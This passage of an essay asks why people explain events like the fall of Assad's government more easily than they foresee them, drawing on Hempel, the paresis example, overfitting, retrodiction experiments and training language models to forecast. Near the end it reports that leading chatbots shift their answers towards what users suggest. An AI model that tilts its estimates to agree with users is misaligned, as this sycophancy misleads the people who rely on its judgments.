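People whose job is to explain past events are often demonstrably right. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry passengers commercially, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators suspected that repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal. Engineers at Farnborough in England put a Comet's body in a tank of water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, counting those the aircraft had really made, the cabin split open at the corner of a window-like opening. The investigators then knew what kind of damage to look for in the wrecks. Later that summer, salvage crews recovered a piece of roof from one of them, and it had a crack that began at the same kind of place.

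Geologists also test explanations of events that happened millions of years ago by looking for other traces those events should have left. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare on the Earth's surface but common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth. If so, there should have been an enormous crater of the same age, unless it had formed on sea floor that had since sunk into the Earth's mantle. In 1991 geologists identified one about 180 kilometres wide, buried under the Yucatán peninsula in Mexico.

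Autopsies are a routine check on doctors' diagnoses, which usually prove right. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues (2003) reviewed decades of autopsy studies and estimated that about 8% to 24% of autopsies in a modern American hospital would reveal a major error, meaning doctors had missed something involved in the death. Doctors tend to ask for autopsies in puzzling cases, so the rate for all deaths is probably lower.

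These explanations included claims about things nobody had yet seen, such as a crack, a crater or a diseased organ, and the claims could have turned out false when somebody looked. The investigators also knew a good deal about the causes from other cases, because engineers can test metal fatigue repeatedly in a laboratory and doctors see the same diseases many times. By contrast, the shoppers who chose stockings had no way to check their reasons, and the *New York Times* could not test whether the market would have crashed on 19 October 1987 without the trade deficit.

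The same investigation can include both sorts of explanation. An accident inquiry may establish beyond doubt which part broke and then turn to why the crew did not react in time. A commentary printed with the 2003 reprint of Fischhoff's paper quotes David Woods and colleagues, who warn that people reviewing an accident tend to miss the uncertainties and conflicting demands the staff faced, because knowing the outcome "makes the correct choice seem crystal clear". *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* describes the same danger in medical training, where instructors who know how a simulated case ends may give unfounded explanations for what the trainees did.

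### What is left of step 3

If "well" in step 3 means readily and plausibly, the evidence strongly supports the claim, and people can even explain outcomes that never happened. If it means correctly, the claim holds in some fields but is doubtful in others, including most of politics, where the argument arose. The contrast between bad forecasts of Assad's fall and good explanations of it is therefore partly an illusion, because the forecasts were checked against events within weeks, while most of the explanations have not yet been checked.

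Some of these explanations could still be tested. If low pay broke the army, units with better pay should have held out longer, and records or interviews with former soldiers might show whether they did. Sayigh infers that someone chose not to use the loyal troops around Damascus, which implies that there were orders and that people remember giving or receiving them. An analyst who followed up these implications would be testing explanations as the Comet investigators did, but with worse evidence.

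This is a problem for anyone who wants explanation to replace prediction as the mark of intelligence. The explanations that deserve credit do so because they correctly implied what an investigator would find. That is prediction by the broad definition, but it is not forecasting. The geologists who worked out where to look for a crater had no special ability to predict election winners, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for that. So a narrower step 3 still supports the narrower reading of step 4. People can be very good at explanations that pass such tests while forecasting public events badly, but the examples come more from geology and aviation than from politics, which analysts explain fluently.

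## Why is it easier to explain an outcome than to foresee it?

Hindsight bias and other faults in human judgment explain part of the gap between explaining and forecasting. But even a perfectly careful reasoner would find many events easier to explain than to foresee. This is in tension with the most influential twentieth-century theory of explanation, which holds that explanation and prediction have the same logic.

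### One form for explanation and prediction

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that a complete scientific explanation deduces a description of the event from general laws and particular facts. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury drops. Then the mercury warms too, and it rises because it expands more than glass.

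Anyone who knew these laws and facts beforehand could have deduced that the mercury would drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in what the reasoner already knows. We explain when we start from an event and look for premises that lead to it, and we predict when we start from the premises and derive an event that hasn't happened yet. For them, an explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict the event beforehand.

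Few everyday explanations meet this standard. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Hempel and Oppenheim also discuss a fall in cotton prices in 1946, so steep that exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to one large speculator who began to sell and smaller ones who panicked. This explanation relies on general claims about supply, demand and how people protect their money. Hempel and Oppenheim called it incomplete because nobody could state those claims precisely. Explanations of Assad's fall that cite his soldiers' pay are incomplete in the same way.

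Even if Hempel and Oppenheim were right, people who can truly explain public events may be unable to forecast them, so steps 2 and 3 of the argument need not conflict. The thesis concerns only what someone could have predicted if they had known the explaining facts, and those facts often come to light too late. Hempel adds in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that even an astronomer who predicts the position of Mars has to assume something about the future, for instance that no unexpected comet will hit the planet. An astronomer who explains the position afterwards knows whether a comet hit it. So foresight can be harder than explanation even if the two have the same form.

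### The paresis example

The philosopher Michael Scriven denied that explanation and prediction have the same form. His best-known counterexample is paresis, a late stage of syphilis that attacks the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, but most of them never do. Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), puts the share who get it at about 25%.

Suppose 250 of a doctor's 1,000 patients with untreated syphilis will develop paresis, but the doctor cannot tell which ones. The best forecast for each patient is 25%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the doctor had to answer yes or no, the best answer would be no for every patient, which would be wrong for the 250 who develop paresis. Yet once a patient has paresis, the doctor can say with 100% certainty that syphilis caused it.

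The doctor's understanding has not improved between the two visits. The forecast depended on the probability of the effect given the cause, while the explanation depended on the probability of the cause given the effect. The first probability can be 25% when the second is 100%.

Both figures simplify the history of the disease. *Selections and Abstracts*, an old medical digest, reports a study of 4,134 Austrian army officers who caught syphilis between 1880 and 1900. About 5% of them (198) had developed paresis. Using 5% instead of 25% makes the contrast even sharper.

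The cause of paresis was long uncertain. In his 1894 note *The Relation of Syphilis to General Paresis*, Frederick Peterson reported that 30% to 40% of patients with paresis had no known history of syphilis. He concluded that syphilis was a frequent but not constant factor, which prepared the body for the more direct action of alcohol, sexual excess, heredity and mental strain. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of people who had died of paresis. Before then, a doctor could have blamed overwork for a particular case and sounded reasonable. We can now infer syphilis from paresis with certainty only because scientists did a great deal of work to exclude the other causes.

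#### Rare events and common ones

Krueger (2020), in *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, uses probability theory to generalise the point. In the example, exactly one of four possible causes is present at any time, and each has a 25% chance of being the one.

| Causes that always produce the event | Chance of the event beforehand | Chance that a given one of these was responsible, once the event has happened |
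|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 25% | 100% |
| Three of the four | 75% | 33% |

The rare event is harder to predict than the common one but easier to explain, because three causes could have produced the common one. Krueger thinks this is part of the appeal of myths and legends, where a rare cause brings about an extraordinary outcome. In the *Iliad*, Achilles flies into a rage twice, and each time a single act provokes him.

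Krueger's calculation assumes that only one cause can be present at a time, which is roughly true of diseases with a single known cause but rarely true of politics. In Syria, low pay, corruption and distracted allies had all been present together for years. Analysts who ask which of them mattered most therefore have a harder question to answer than the doctor, although the fall of a long-lived government is a rare event that seems to call for one striking cause.

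#### Hempel's reply

Hempel did not accept that syphilis explains paresis. Only someone with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why one person won and thousands of other ticket holders lost. By the same reasoning, an explanation of paresis would have to include whatever separates the 250 patients from the other 750.

Sometimes the fact that explains an outcome can be learned only from the outcome itself. In Hempel's example, some people develop skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation, but most don't. If some people are sensitive to radiation and always develop cancer after enough of it, doctors learn that an exposed person was sensitive only when that person falls ill. Exposure and sensitivity together explain the cancer, and a doctor who had known about both would have predicted it. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing" because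 the cancer is the only evidence of the sensitivity that explains it. He argued that they are not circular, because nobody is using the sensitivity to prove that the patient has cancer. He added that researchers might one day find a separate test for sensitivity, which would let doctors predict the cancer.

On this reply, the thesis still holds for ideal arguments, but in practice a person explaining an event has an advantage over a forecaster because they can use the event itself as evidence. Scriven had made the same observation about a collapsed bridge. Inspectors may have seen signs of metal fatigue beforehand, but only the collapse proved that the fatigue was bad enough to bring the bridge down.

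Self-evidencing explanations are common in politics. People say that Assad's government fell because it was more fragile than it looked, and their main evidence that it was fragile is that it fell. This explanation is useful only if there is independent evidence of the fragility, such as desertion rates or unpaid wages from the autumn of 2024. Without such evidence, the same person could have said, if Assad had survived, that his government was stronger than it looked.

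#### Where the debate stands

Hempel split his thesis into two claims, one of which is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Both Hempel and Salmon accepted this claim for explanations that deduce an event from strict laws, where it is almost trivially true. But Salmon thought the paresis example refutes it for explanations based on statistical laws, which give only a probability.

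Hempel left open the converse claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, and it has held up less well. A sudden drop in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, since low air pressure causes both. Sailors predicted the tides from the moon long before Newton, without knowing why the two were connected. Similarly, we can predict when the neighbour who leaves the house at eight every morning will leave tomorrow without knowing why.

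Salmon drew a more radical lesson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes. On his first theory, we explain an event by identifying all the factors that change its probability and stating the correct probabilities. These can be low, so an unlikely event can have as good an explanation as a likely one. If nothing distinguished the 250 patients from the other 750, then "untreated syphilis, 25%" would be the complete explanation. Salmon accepted the uncomfortable consequence that the same information would explain why one patient became ill and why another did not. He later decided that probabilities were not enough and that explaining an event requires tracing the physical processes that lead to it. Philosophers have developed many more causal theories since about 1990, some of which the same encyclopedia surveys in *Causal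 Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023).

On a causal view of explanation, people can explain events they could not forecast because they can find out what caused an event without having known beforehand that those causes would be enough to produce it. Step 3 of the argument is then consistent with step 2, but step 3 is true only if the causes people name are the real ones.

### The past leaves traces and the future does not

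An event usually has many effects, and a few of them are enough to show that it happened. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagined that President Nixon pressed a button to launch a nuclear attack. Pressing it would leave a fingerprint on the button, the sound of a click on a tape, a slightly warmer wire and light travelling out through the window. An investigator would need to find only one or two of these traces, so a conspirator who wanted to hide the act would have to remove them all.

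The philosopher Carol Cleland applied this idea to the sciences that study the past. A volcanic eruption spreads ash and rock widely, and geologists need only a small part of this material to work out that it happened. To predict an eruption, they would have to know about the magma, the pressure and the strength of the rock above, and one missing condition could make the forecast wrong. Incomplete information is therefore a much smaller problem when inferring a past event from a few of its effects than when predicting a future event, which depends on all its causes acting together.

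Lewis made the stronger claim that, given the laws of nature, each small set of traces strictly determines the event that left it. Adam Elga objected in 2000 that this is false under the laws physicists use, because a fingerprint could in principle have formed in some extremely unlikely way without anyone touching the button. Cleland's argument does not need strict determination, since geologists accept overwhelming probability. Physicists usually trace the asymmetry to the early universe, which was highly ordered and has become more disordered ever since.

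The asymmetry has exceptions. A cup of hot coffee left on a desk will predictably be at room temperature by evening. But if a cup is already at room temperature, its temperature doesn't show how hot it was in the morning, or whether it was ever hot. When things settle into the same final state whatever their starting point, the final state is easy to predict, but the starting point may be impossible to work out.

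Traces of past events also decay, though people sometimes give up on them too early. The colour of dinosaurs was once often cited as a fact nobody could ever recover, but in 2010 palaeontologists identified pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers and worked out that a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail with reddish-brown stripes.

The collapse of the Syrian army left abandoned vehicles, videos, official papers and many witnesses. A forecaster in November 2024 had none of these. There was evidence about possible causes, such as low pay, but it was also compatible with the government lasting another ten years. The traces an event leaves, however, are usually better evidence of what happened than of why. Thousands of people saw soldiers leave their posts, but the decision not to use the loyal troops near Damascus may be recorded only in a few people's memories.

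### Fitting the past too closely

People who explain an outcome can adjust their story until it fits. Statisticians call the numerical version of this problem overfitting, and they can calculate how much it worsens predictions.

Suppose a researcher has 50 observations, such as how long each of 50 governments survived a rebellion, measured in some convenient unit, and explains the differences with a formula. The formula has 10 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which set the weight given to things such as army pay and food prices. Each observation is the sum of a true value, which the formula would give with the right parameters, and random noise with a variance of 1. Even someone who knew the right parameters would therefore have an average squared error of 1.

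The researcher does not know them, and chooses the ones that minimize the squared error on the 50 observations.

1. The total squared noise in the 50 observations is 50 on average.
2. Each parameter can bend the formula towards the noise, and on average absorbs 1 unit of it. Ten parameters absorb 10.
3. That leaves 40 units spread over 50 observations, an average error of 0.8.
4. The absorbed noise has pushed the formula away from the truth, by an average squared distance of 10/50, or 0.2.
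5. Fresh outcomes, under the same conditions as the original 50, have fresh noise with a variance of 1. The formula's own error of 0.2 comes on top, so the average error is 1.2.

The fitted formula is 20% more accurate than the true formula on old data but 20% less accurate on new data. The gap widens with the number of parameters.

| Parameters fitted to 50 observations | Average error on those observations | Average error on fresh outcomes |
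|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 0 | 2.00 |

With 50 parameters, the researcher can account for every rebellion perfectly but will predict the next ones worse than with any smaller number of parameters in the table. This holds even if army pay, food prices and the other factors have no effect on how long governments last. The formula with 10 parameters would then still appear to explain a fifth of the variation.

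The figures apply to least squares, the standard method of fitting. With other methods, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a model will predict. Large neural networks can have more parameters than training examples and still predict well, because the way engineers train them favours some of the possible fits over others.

Explaining a single event in words carries a risk similar to overfitting a formula to data, and probably worse. There is one outcome to account for, thousands of earlier facts to choose from, and no limit on how many the explainer may use. Statisticians guard against overfitting by testing the formula on data they set aside. A forecaster gets this test automatically, because nobody can adjust a forecast to fit an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

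#### Explanatory and predictive modelling

The statistician Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that explaining and predicting call for different models, even when researchers are completely honest. A prediction's expected error is the sum of noise, bias from leaving out or misdescribing something real, and variance from estimating the parameters with limited data. A researcher who wants to explain tries above all to remove bias, because a biased model misrepresents the causes. One who wants to predict cares only about the total error, and may accept some bias to reduce the variance.

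A model known to be wrong can therefore predict better than the right one. In the example above, each parameter adds 1/50, or 0.02, to the error on fresh outcomes. Suppose food prices affect how long governments survive, but so slightly that ignoring them adds only 0.01 to the error. The researcher will predict better by leaving food prices out, although a full explanation should include them. With 1,000 observations, each parameter adds only 0.001, so including food prices improves the predictions.

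The two kinds of model can also use different information. Shmueli's example is the final price in an online auction. The number of bidders helps to explain the price, but nobody knows it until the auction is over, so it can't be used to predict the price at the start. Many of the facts that explain Assad's fall were also unknown beforehand. How quickly Aleppo fell helps to explain why the soldiers further south lost heart, but nobody making a forecast on 26 November could have known it.

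Shmueli complained that researchers often take a model's fit to past data as a sign that it would predict well. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts made the related complaint that social scientists had long preferred plausible causal stories and seldom checked whether these could predict anything. They wanted researchers to test explanations on data that had not been used to produce them.

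Hofman and colleagues also showed that the results of such tests can be ambiguous. They asked how well one can predict the number of times people will share a post on Twitter, and got very different answers from the same data depending on reasonable choices, such as which posts to include and how to measure success. They added that complex social systems may be predictable only up to a limit. A low score can therefore mean either that the theory is wrong or that the theory is sound but the outcome is partly unpredictable. Either explanation could apply to the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge.

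### Experiments that compare the two directions

If explaining is easier mainly because it comes with more evidence and an easier test, the advantage should disappear when people have equally good evidence for both tasks and do not know either answer. Several experiments have tested this by comparing prediction with retrodiction, which means inferring earlier events from later ones. These experiments leave out the greatest advantage of explaining after the fact, which is knowing the outcome.

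In *Is the Mind Inherently Forward-Looking?*, Jones and Pashler (2007) tested the idea, familiar from Hawkins's work, that the brain is built to look ahead. They showed people sequences of shapes in which some shapes tended to follow others. They then showed one shape and asked which shape reliably came after it or which reliably came before it. People never did better on the question about what came after, even when warned to expect it.

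*Looking forwards and backwards* describes a similar comparison in physical reasoning, where people judged either what would happen next or what must have happened before. Average performance was similar, but people's answers about the past varied more. *Forward and backward prediction in learning and perception* points to further evidence that people learn what tends to come before something as well as what tends to follow it.

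There is a mathematical reason to expect symmetry in the experiment with shapes. Suppose a process keeps the same character over time, like weather in a place with no seasons. We can learn exactly as much about Tuesday's weather from Monday's as about Monday's from Tuesday's, because the information two things share is the same in both directions. And because the process is steady, Tuesday is related to Wednesday as Monday is to Tuesday. So Tuesday's weather is equally informative about the day before and the day after. The information theorist Thomas Cover stated a general version of this result in 1994.

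People also choose their direction of reasoning to suit the problem. *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,299 participants. People reasoned backwards, from an outcome to what usually comes before it, when there were more possible futures than possible present situations, and forwards when many present situations led to few outcomes.

#### Causes and symptoms

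Some experiments have found that people use their knowledge of causes differently when predicting than when explaining. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1980) asked people whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. The two are equally likely if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Many people said so, but a clear majority of the rest chose the first. Reasoning from cause to effect seems to feel more natural than reasoning from effect to cause.

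Reasoning that feels natural is not necessarily more accurate. In *Asymmetries in Predictive and Diagnostic Reasoning* (2011), Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people to judge how likely an everyday effect was given its cause, and how likely the cause was given the effect. They also asked how strong the cause was, how common it was and how often the effect occurred without it. From these answers they calculated what each person's two judgments should have been.

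Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of a group are depressed. Depression alone makes a person tired 60% of the time, and other causes, such as a new baby, make half of all people tired whether or not they are depressed. A depressed person has a 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, chance of not being tired from either kind of cause, so the right prediction is that a depressed person has an 80% chance of being tired. To infer depression from tiredness, we also need to count the tired people who aren't depressed. In this group, 24% are depressed and tired, and 35% are tired but not depressed, so a tired person has a 24/59, or 41%, chance of being depressed.

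Fernbach and colleagues found that people's diagnostic judgments, from effect to cause, were close to the calculated answers. Their predictions were too low because they considered the cause in the question and neglected the others. In the example, they would answer nearer 60% than 80%. Similarly, a forecaster judging whether an offensive will topple a government may forget that a coup or a bankruptcy could also do it. Tetlock's foxes made the opposite error, giving estimates that were too high, when he asked them about many detailed scenarios.

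#### Strangers' lives

The experiment closest to public events used television drama. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal asymmetries in inferring unobserved past and future events*, showed 36 people scenes of about two minutes from the series *Why Women Kill*. Some watched the scenes in order and wrote down what they thought would happen next. Others watched them in reverse order and wrote down what they thought had just happened. The researchers compared the answers with a list of the story's events, including those the viewers could infer but never saw. They repeated the experiment with 37 people and another series, *The Chair*.

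People were no better at guessing the scene immediately before than the scene immediately after. But their answers also mentioned more distant events, and they were much better at guessing the past ones. In total, they named 1.6 times as many real past events as future ones in the first experiment, and 4 times as many in the second. They made about the same number of guesses in both directions, so the difference was in accuracy.

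This is mostly because the characters talked more about the past than the future. In the scenes from *Why Women Kill*, they mentioned past events 52 times and future ones 30 times. In *The Chair*, the counts were 46 and 7. Viewers were much better at inferring events that somebody had mentioned, and somewhat better at inferring events next to those. For the remaining events, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between past and future, although few correct guesses were left to compare. They also analysed a large collection of dialogue from novels, films, television and real conversations, and found that people generally talk more about the past.

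The viewers were better at looking backwards because they had access to other people's memories, which are a kind of trace, and not because they had a special talent for it. Similarly, the analysts who explained Assad's fall could read interviews with officers who had watched it happen, which nobody could have conducted beforehand. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that explanation is a separate mental ability that works well where prediction fails. People seem to be about equally good at inferring the past and predicting the future when the evidence is equally good, but the evidence about the past is usually better.

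### What is an explanation worth if it predicts nothing?

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help with forecasting. Doctors who know that untreated syphilis causes paresis cannot tell which 250 of the 1,000 patients will get it, but they can give penicillin to all 1,000 and prevent nearly every case. Similarly, inspectors may have been unable to foresee a bridge's collapse. If they rule out overloading and outside damage and conclude that metal fatigue was the cause, they know not to blame the lorry driver who was crossing at the time, and they know what to look for in other bridges of the same design.

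Both uses rely on conditional predictions about what would happen if someone acted differently. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means being able to say how it would have changed if its causes had been different. If low pay helped to break Assad's army, then better pay would have made it hold out longer. Another government that pays its soldiers badly then has a reason to raise their wages, even if nobody can predict when its army would collapse.

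Explanations can also predict new evidence about the past. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin pointed out that biologists regard Darwin's theory as a great explanation, although nobody has used it to predict the emergence of a new species. Hempel answered that the theory explains less detail than people suppose, and that anyone who knew enough about the dinosaurs and their surroundings to explain their extinction could have predicted that it was at least probable. A simpler answer is that the theory can help biologists predict what fossils they will find. They knew of fish from about 380 million years ago and four-legged animals from about 365 million years ago, so Neil Shubin, Ted Daeschler and their colleagues looked for an intermediate form in Canadian rocks about 375 million years old. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and with wrist-like bones in its fins.

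Cleland, in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, warns against overrating such successes. She argues that researchers often accept a hypothesis about a particular past event without any successful prediction, and rarely reject one because a prediction failed, since most of their predictions are too vague to be decisive. In her view, researchers accept the hypothesis that best explains a varied set of traces, and they may choose between rival hypotheses on the basis of one newly found trace, whether or not anyone expected it.

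She may well be right about how geologists work. A trace can favour one explanation over another if it was more likely on the first than on the second, whether or not anyone predicted it. Public predictions are useful because they stop people adjusting an explanation to fit a trace they have already found. Geologists can do without such predictions when they have many traces and few rival explanations. Commentators on a coup need them more, because they usually have many explanations to choose from and little new evidence to come.

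Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, takes a position between Hempel and his critics. She treats explanations as mental tools that help people generate new predictions, but does not try to revive Hempel's claim that explanation and prediction have the same form. Paresis fits her view well. Once doctors learned that syphilis caused paresis, they could predict that paresis would become rarer as treatment spread, which was a better forecast than any they could make about one patient.

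Some explanations offer none of this. Krueger suggests that people may value them for the sense of meaning they give, and notes that conspiracy theories also give a sense of meaning but make no testable predictions. Someone who says that Assad fell because his time had come may find the thought satisfying, but it does not help a historian decide which archive to search or another ruler decide what to change. The same explanation would have fit equally well if he had fallen in 2012.

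## Would a human-like AI inherit poor forecasting?

The bolder reading of step 5 holds only if whatever makes people weak forecasters also affects a human-like AI. One possible shared cause is the way both learn.

### Learning from answers that already exist

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that brains and language models both learn almost entirely by postdiction, which means correcting their guesses about things already settled. He was asking whether a system that learned only this way would be safe, but his account also suggests why a lifetime of guessing might do little to improve a person's forecasts.

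Byrnes imagines opening a parcel, expecting a book and finding a screwdriver. For a fraction of a second after light from the screwdriver reaches the eye, the brain still expects a book, and then the surprise corrects the belief. The contents were settled when somebody packed the parcel. Next-word training works the same way. A program hides the next word of a text, compares the model's guess with the real word and adjusts the model. When OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, people had probably written most of the hidden words years earlier.

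In another example, a passenger boards an 8:00 train due at 9:00 and predicts that it will be early. It arrives at 9:15. To learn from the forecast itself, the passenger would have to recall what they knew at 8:00 and work out what they should have concluded from it. Byrnes thinks people rarely do this, because the brain keeps no saved copies of its earlier states. The best they can do is start from what they believe now and undo the most obvious recent changes. He thinks superforecasters and unusually good investors make the effort, and he takes hindsight bias as evidence that most people do it badly.

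#### Why the earlier state of mind is hard to recover

A psychological theory of hindsight bias supports Byrnes's point about memory. Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed in *Hindsight Bias* (2000) that people who cannot remember an earlier judgment work it out again, using knowledge they have since updated.

Suppose someone is asked whether cake or pie contains more cholesterol. She would go by saturated fat, but she doesn't know which has more of it, so she goes by calories and answers "pie". When she learns that the answer is cake, she assumes, without noticing, that cake has more saturated fat. A week later, asked what she had answered, she repeats her reasoning, stops at saturated fat and says "cake". She gets it wrong because she has applied her old reasoning to new information, not because she is lying or flattering herself.

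In two studies, the three psychologists found that people's knowledge did shift towards the answer they had been given. Their model accounted for 75% of the cases in which people's memories moved towards the right answer or away from it. Helping people recall what they had known reduced the bias. In computer simulations, the model also produced a smaller bias for people who knew more to begin with, which matches what Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had found in their meta-analysis.

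On this theory, hindsight bias is a by-product of updating beliefs, which is useful. Someone who wants to know about cholesterol is better off with the corrected belief and has little use for a record of the mistake. Only a person trying to improve as a forecaster needs that record. A rival explanation is anchoring, in which the right answer pulls later estimates towards itself. Kreis (2021) describes a way to separate the two. If updating is the cause, any relevant information that changes what people know should produce the bias, even if it doesn't include the answer.

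#### How much of the claim survives

Byrnes's claim is too strong for learning over a few seconds. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys juice shortly after a signal such as a light. Dopamine neurons responded to the juice at first, but after training they responded to the signal instead, and their activity dropped if the juice did not arrive. The monkeys' brains made a prediction and corrected it when it failed. Byrnes accepts that the standard computer model of this kind of learning is predictive.

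People can also learn from longer-range forecasts if they still hold them when they find out what happened. In Byrnes's example, a driver goes to a shop to buy bread and finds a "closed" sign. The sign contradicts both what the driver expected to see next and the plan made ten minutes earlier, because that plan was still active. A forecast made in January about a government in December has usually faded by then, or changed so gradually that the person who made it never notices.

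So the delay matters more than whether the answer was already settled when the person guessed. The longer people wait, the more of their original reasoning they lose. Weather forecasters avoid this by writing down a probability and checking it the next day. But even a perfect record would not be enough for everyone. The Canadian taxpayers remembered being late in earlier years and still expected to be on time.

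### Which weaknesses would a machine share?

Overwritten memory is only one of the causes of weak human forecasting. The table considers five of them for each sense of "human-like".

| Cause in people | AI with human-like workings | AI with a human range of abilities | AI that imitates human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce feedback on forecasts | Shares it by default, but developers can supply the feedback | Need not share it, since people with good feedback learn to forecast well | Copies the forecasts of people who had little feedback |
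| Overwritten memory | Shares it if new learning replaces old, unless developers keep earlier copies | Need not share it, since people can keep written records | Claims to have known it all along, as people do |
| Little time per question | Does not share it, since time depends on what someone will pay for | Need not share it, since people can take longer | Copies hurried answers |
| Motives other than accuracy | Shares them only if it has similar wishes | Need not share them, since some people forecast for accuracy alone | Copies loyal, boastful or cautious answers |
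| Neglect of base rates | Shares it if the cause lies in how brains weigh evidence | Need not share it, since training helps people start from a base rate | Copies the neglect |

A human-like AI need not inherit anything in the third column, because superforecasters are human. The last column is nearly the opposite, because copying people faithfully includes copying their faults. The main dispute is about the second column.

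A chatbot has no career to protect, but its training may distort its forecasts, much as wanting attention may lead a pundit to exaggerate. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, and people like agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants shifted towards answers their users had suggested. If a user confidently tells such an assistant that Assad will survive the year, the assistant may raise its estimate of his chances for reasons unrelated to Syria.

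Base-rate neglect is the easiest of the five to measure. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 990 also test positive. So a person who tests positive has a 90 in 1,080, or 8.3%, chance of being ill. In 1982 David Eddy reported that about 95 of 100 doctors, given a similar problem, put the chance near 75%.

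Language models learned from text written by people who make this mistake, and at first they made it too. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. The newest models mostly avoid it. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on invented cases, some with exactly the figures above. When asked directly for a probability, they made almost no error. Two small, older models did much worse when the numbers appeared inside a story. On four such problems, GPT-4o mini missed by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3 8B by 30.

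The improvement suggests that models can pick up a human error from text and later lose it. But these problems all give the base rate, whereas a forecaster in November 2024 had to find one by deciding which governments to count as comparable to Syria's. Tests of arithmetic don't measure that judgment.

### Giving a machine the feedback people lack

A language model is a file, so developers can keep a copy of it. If they stop training it in April 2025, it will have no information about what happened in May. The last date its training text covers is its knowledge cutoff. Developers can use this saved state of mind, which Byrnes's train passenger lacked, to teach forecasting.

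1. Take a model with a known cutoff and collect questions whose answers came later.
2. For each question, choose a date before the answer was known, and let the model read only news published by then.
3. Ask for a probability.
4. Compare it with what happened, and calculate a reward.
5. Adjust the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely, and repeat.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the simplest reward, the negative Brier score, so a model does best on average by stating its actual probability estimate. If the model gives no usable number, the training program can score the answer as the worst possible forecast (−1) or as a forecast of 50% (−0.25). The smaller penalty keeps these failures from dominating what the model learns.

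By the definitions above, this training is also postdiction, because the events had already happened when the model guessed. In ordinary training, the model guesses a hidden next word, but developers usually shuffle the documents, so it may read about Assad's flight to Moscow before it reads an article from the previous month about his strong position. Training on resolved questions instead hides everything after a date. A machine can therefore learn to forecast by postdiction, and Byrnes's claim about how brains and models learn does not imply that either must forecast badly.

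The method also removes the shortage of cases that political analysts face. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 training questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. The model trained on them had to give an answer and its confidence in it.

The reward strongly affected how often the model gave an answer. Chandak and colleagues first used a version of the Brier score, in which a model with confidence *q* gained 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it was right and lost *q*² if it was wrong. If its best guess on a hard question has a 5% chance of being right and it states 5% confidence, its average reward is 0.05 × 0.0975 − 0.95 × 0.0025, or 0.0025. That is barely more than the 0 it gets for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The trained model answered "Unknown"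 with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They then added a full point for a right answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

#### What one experiment found

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of the method on ordinary forecasting questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model released on 28 July 2025, on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a betting site, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The model forecast each event on several dates, and each time it could search only articles that had appeared by then. They then tested it on 230 new events from March to May 2026. Their Brier scores add up the errors for every possible answer, as the Good Judgment Project's did.

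| Forecaster | Top choice correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before this training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training | 50.0% | 0.624 |

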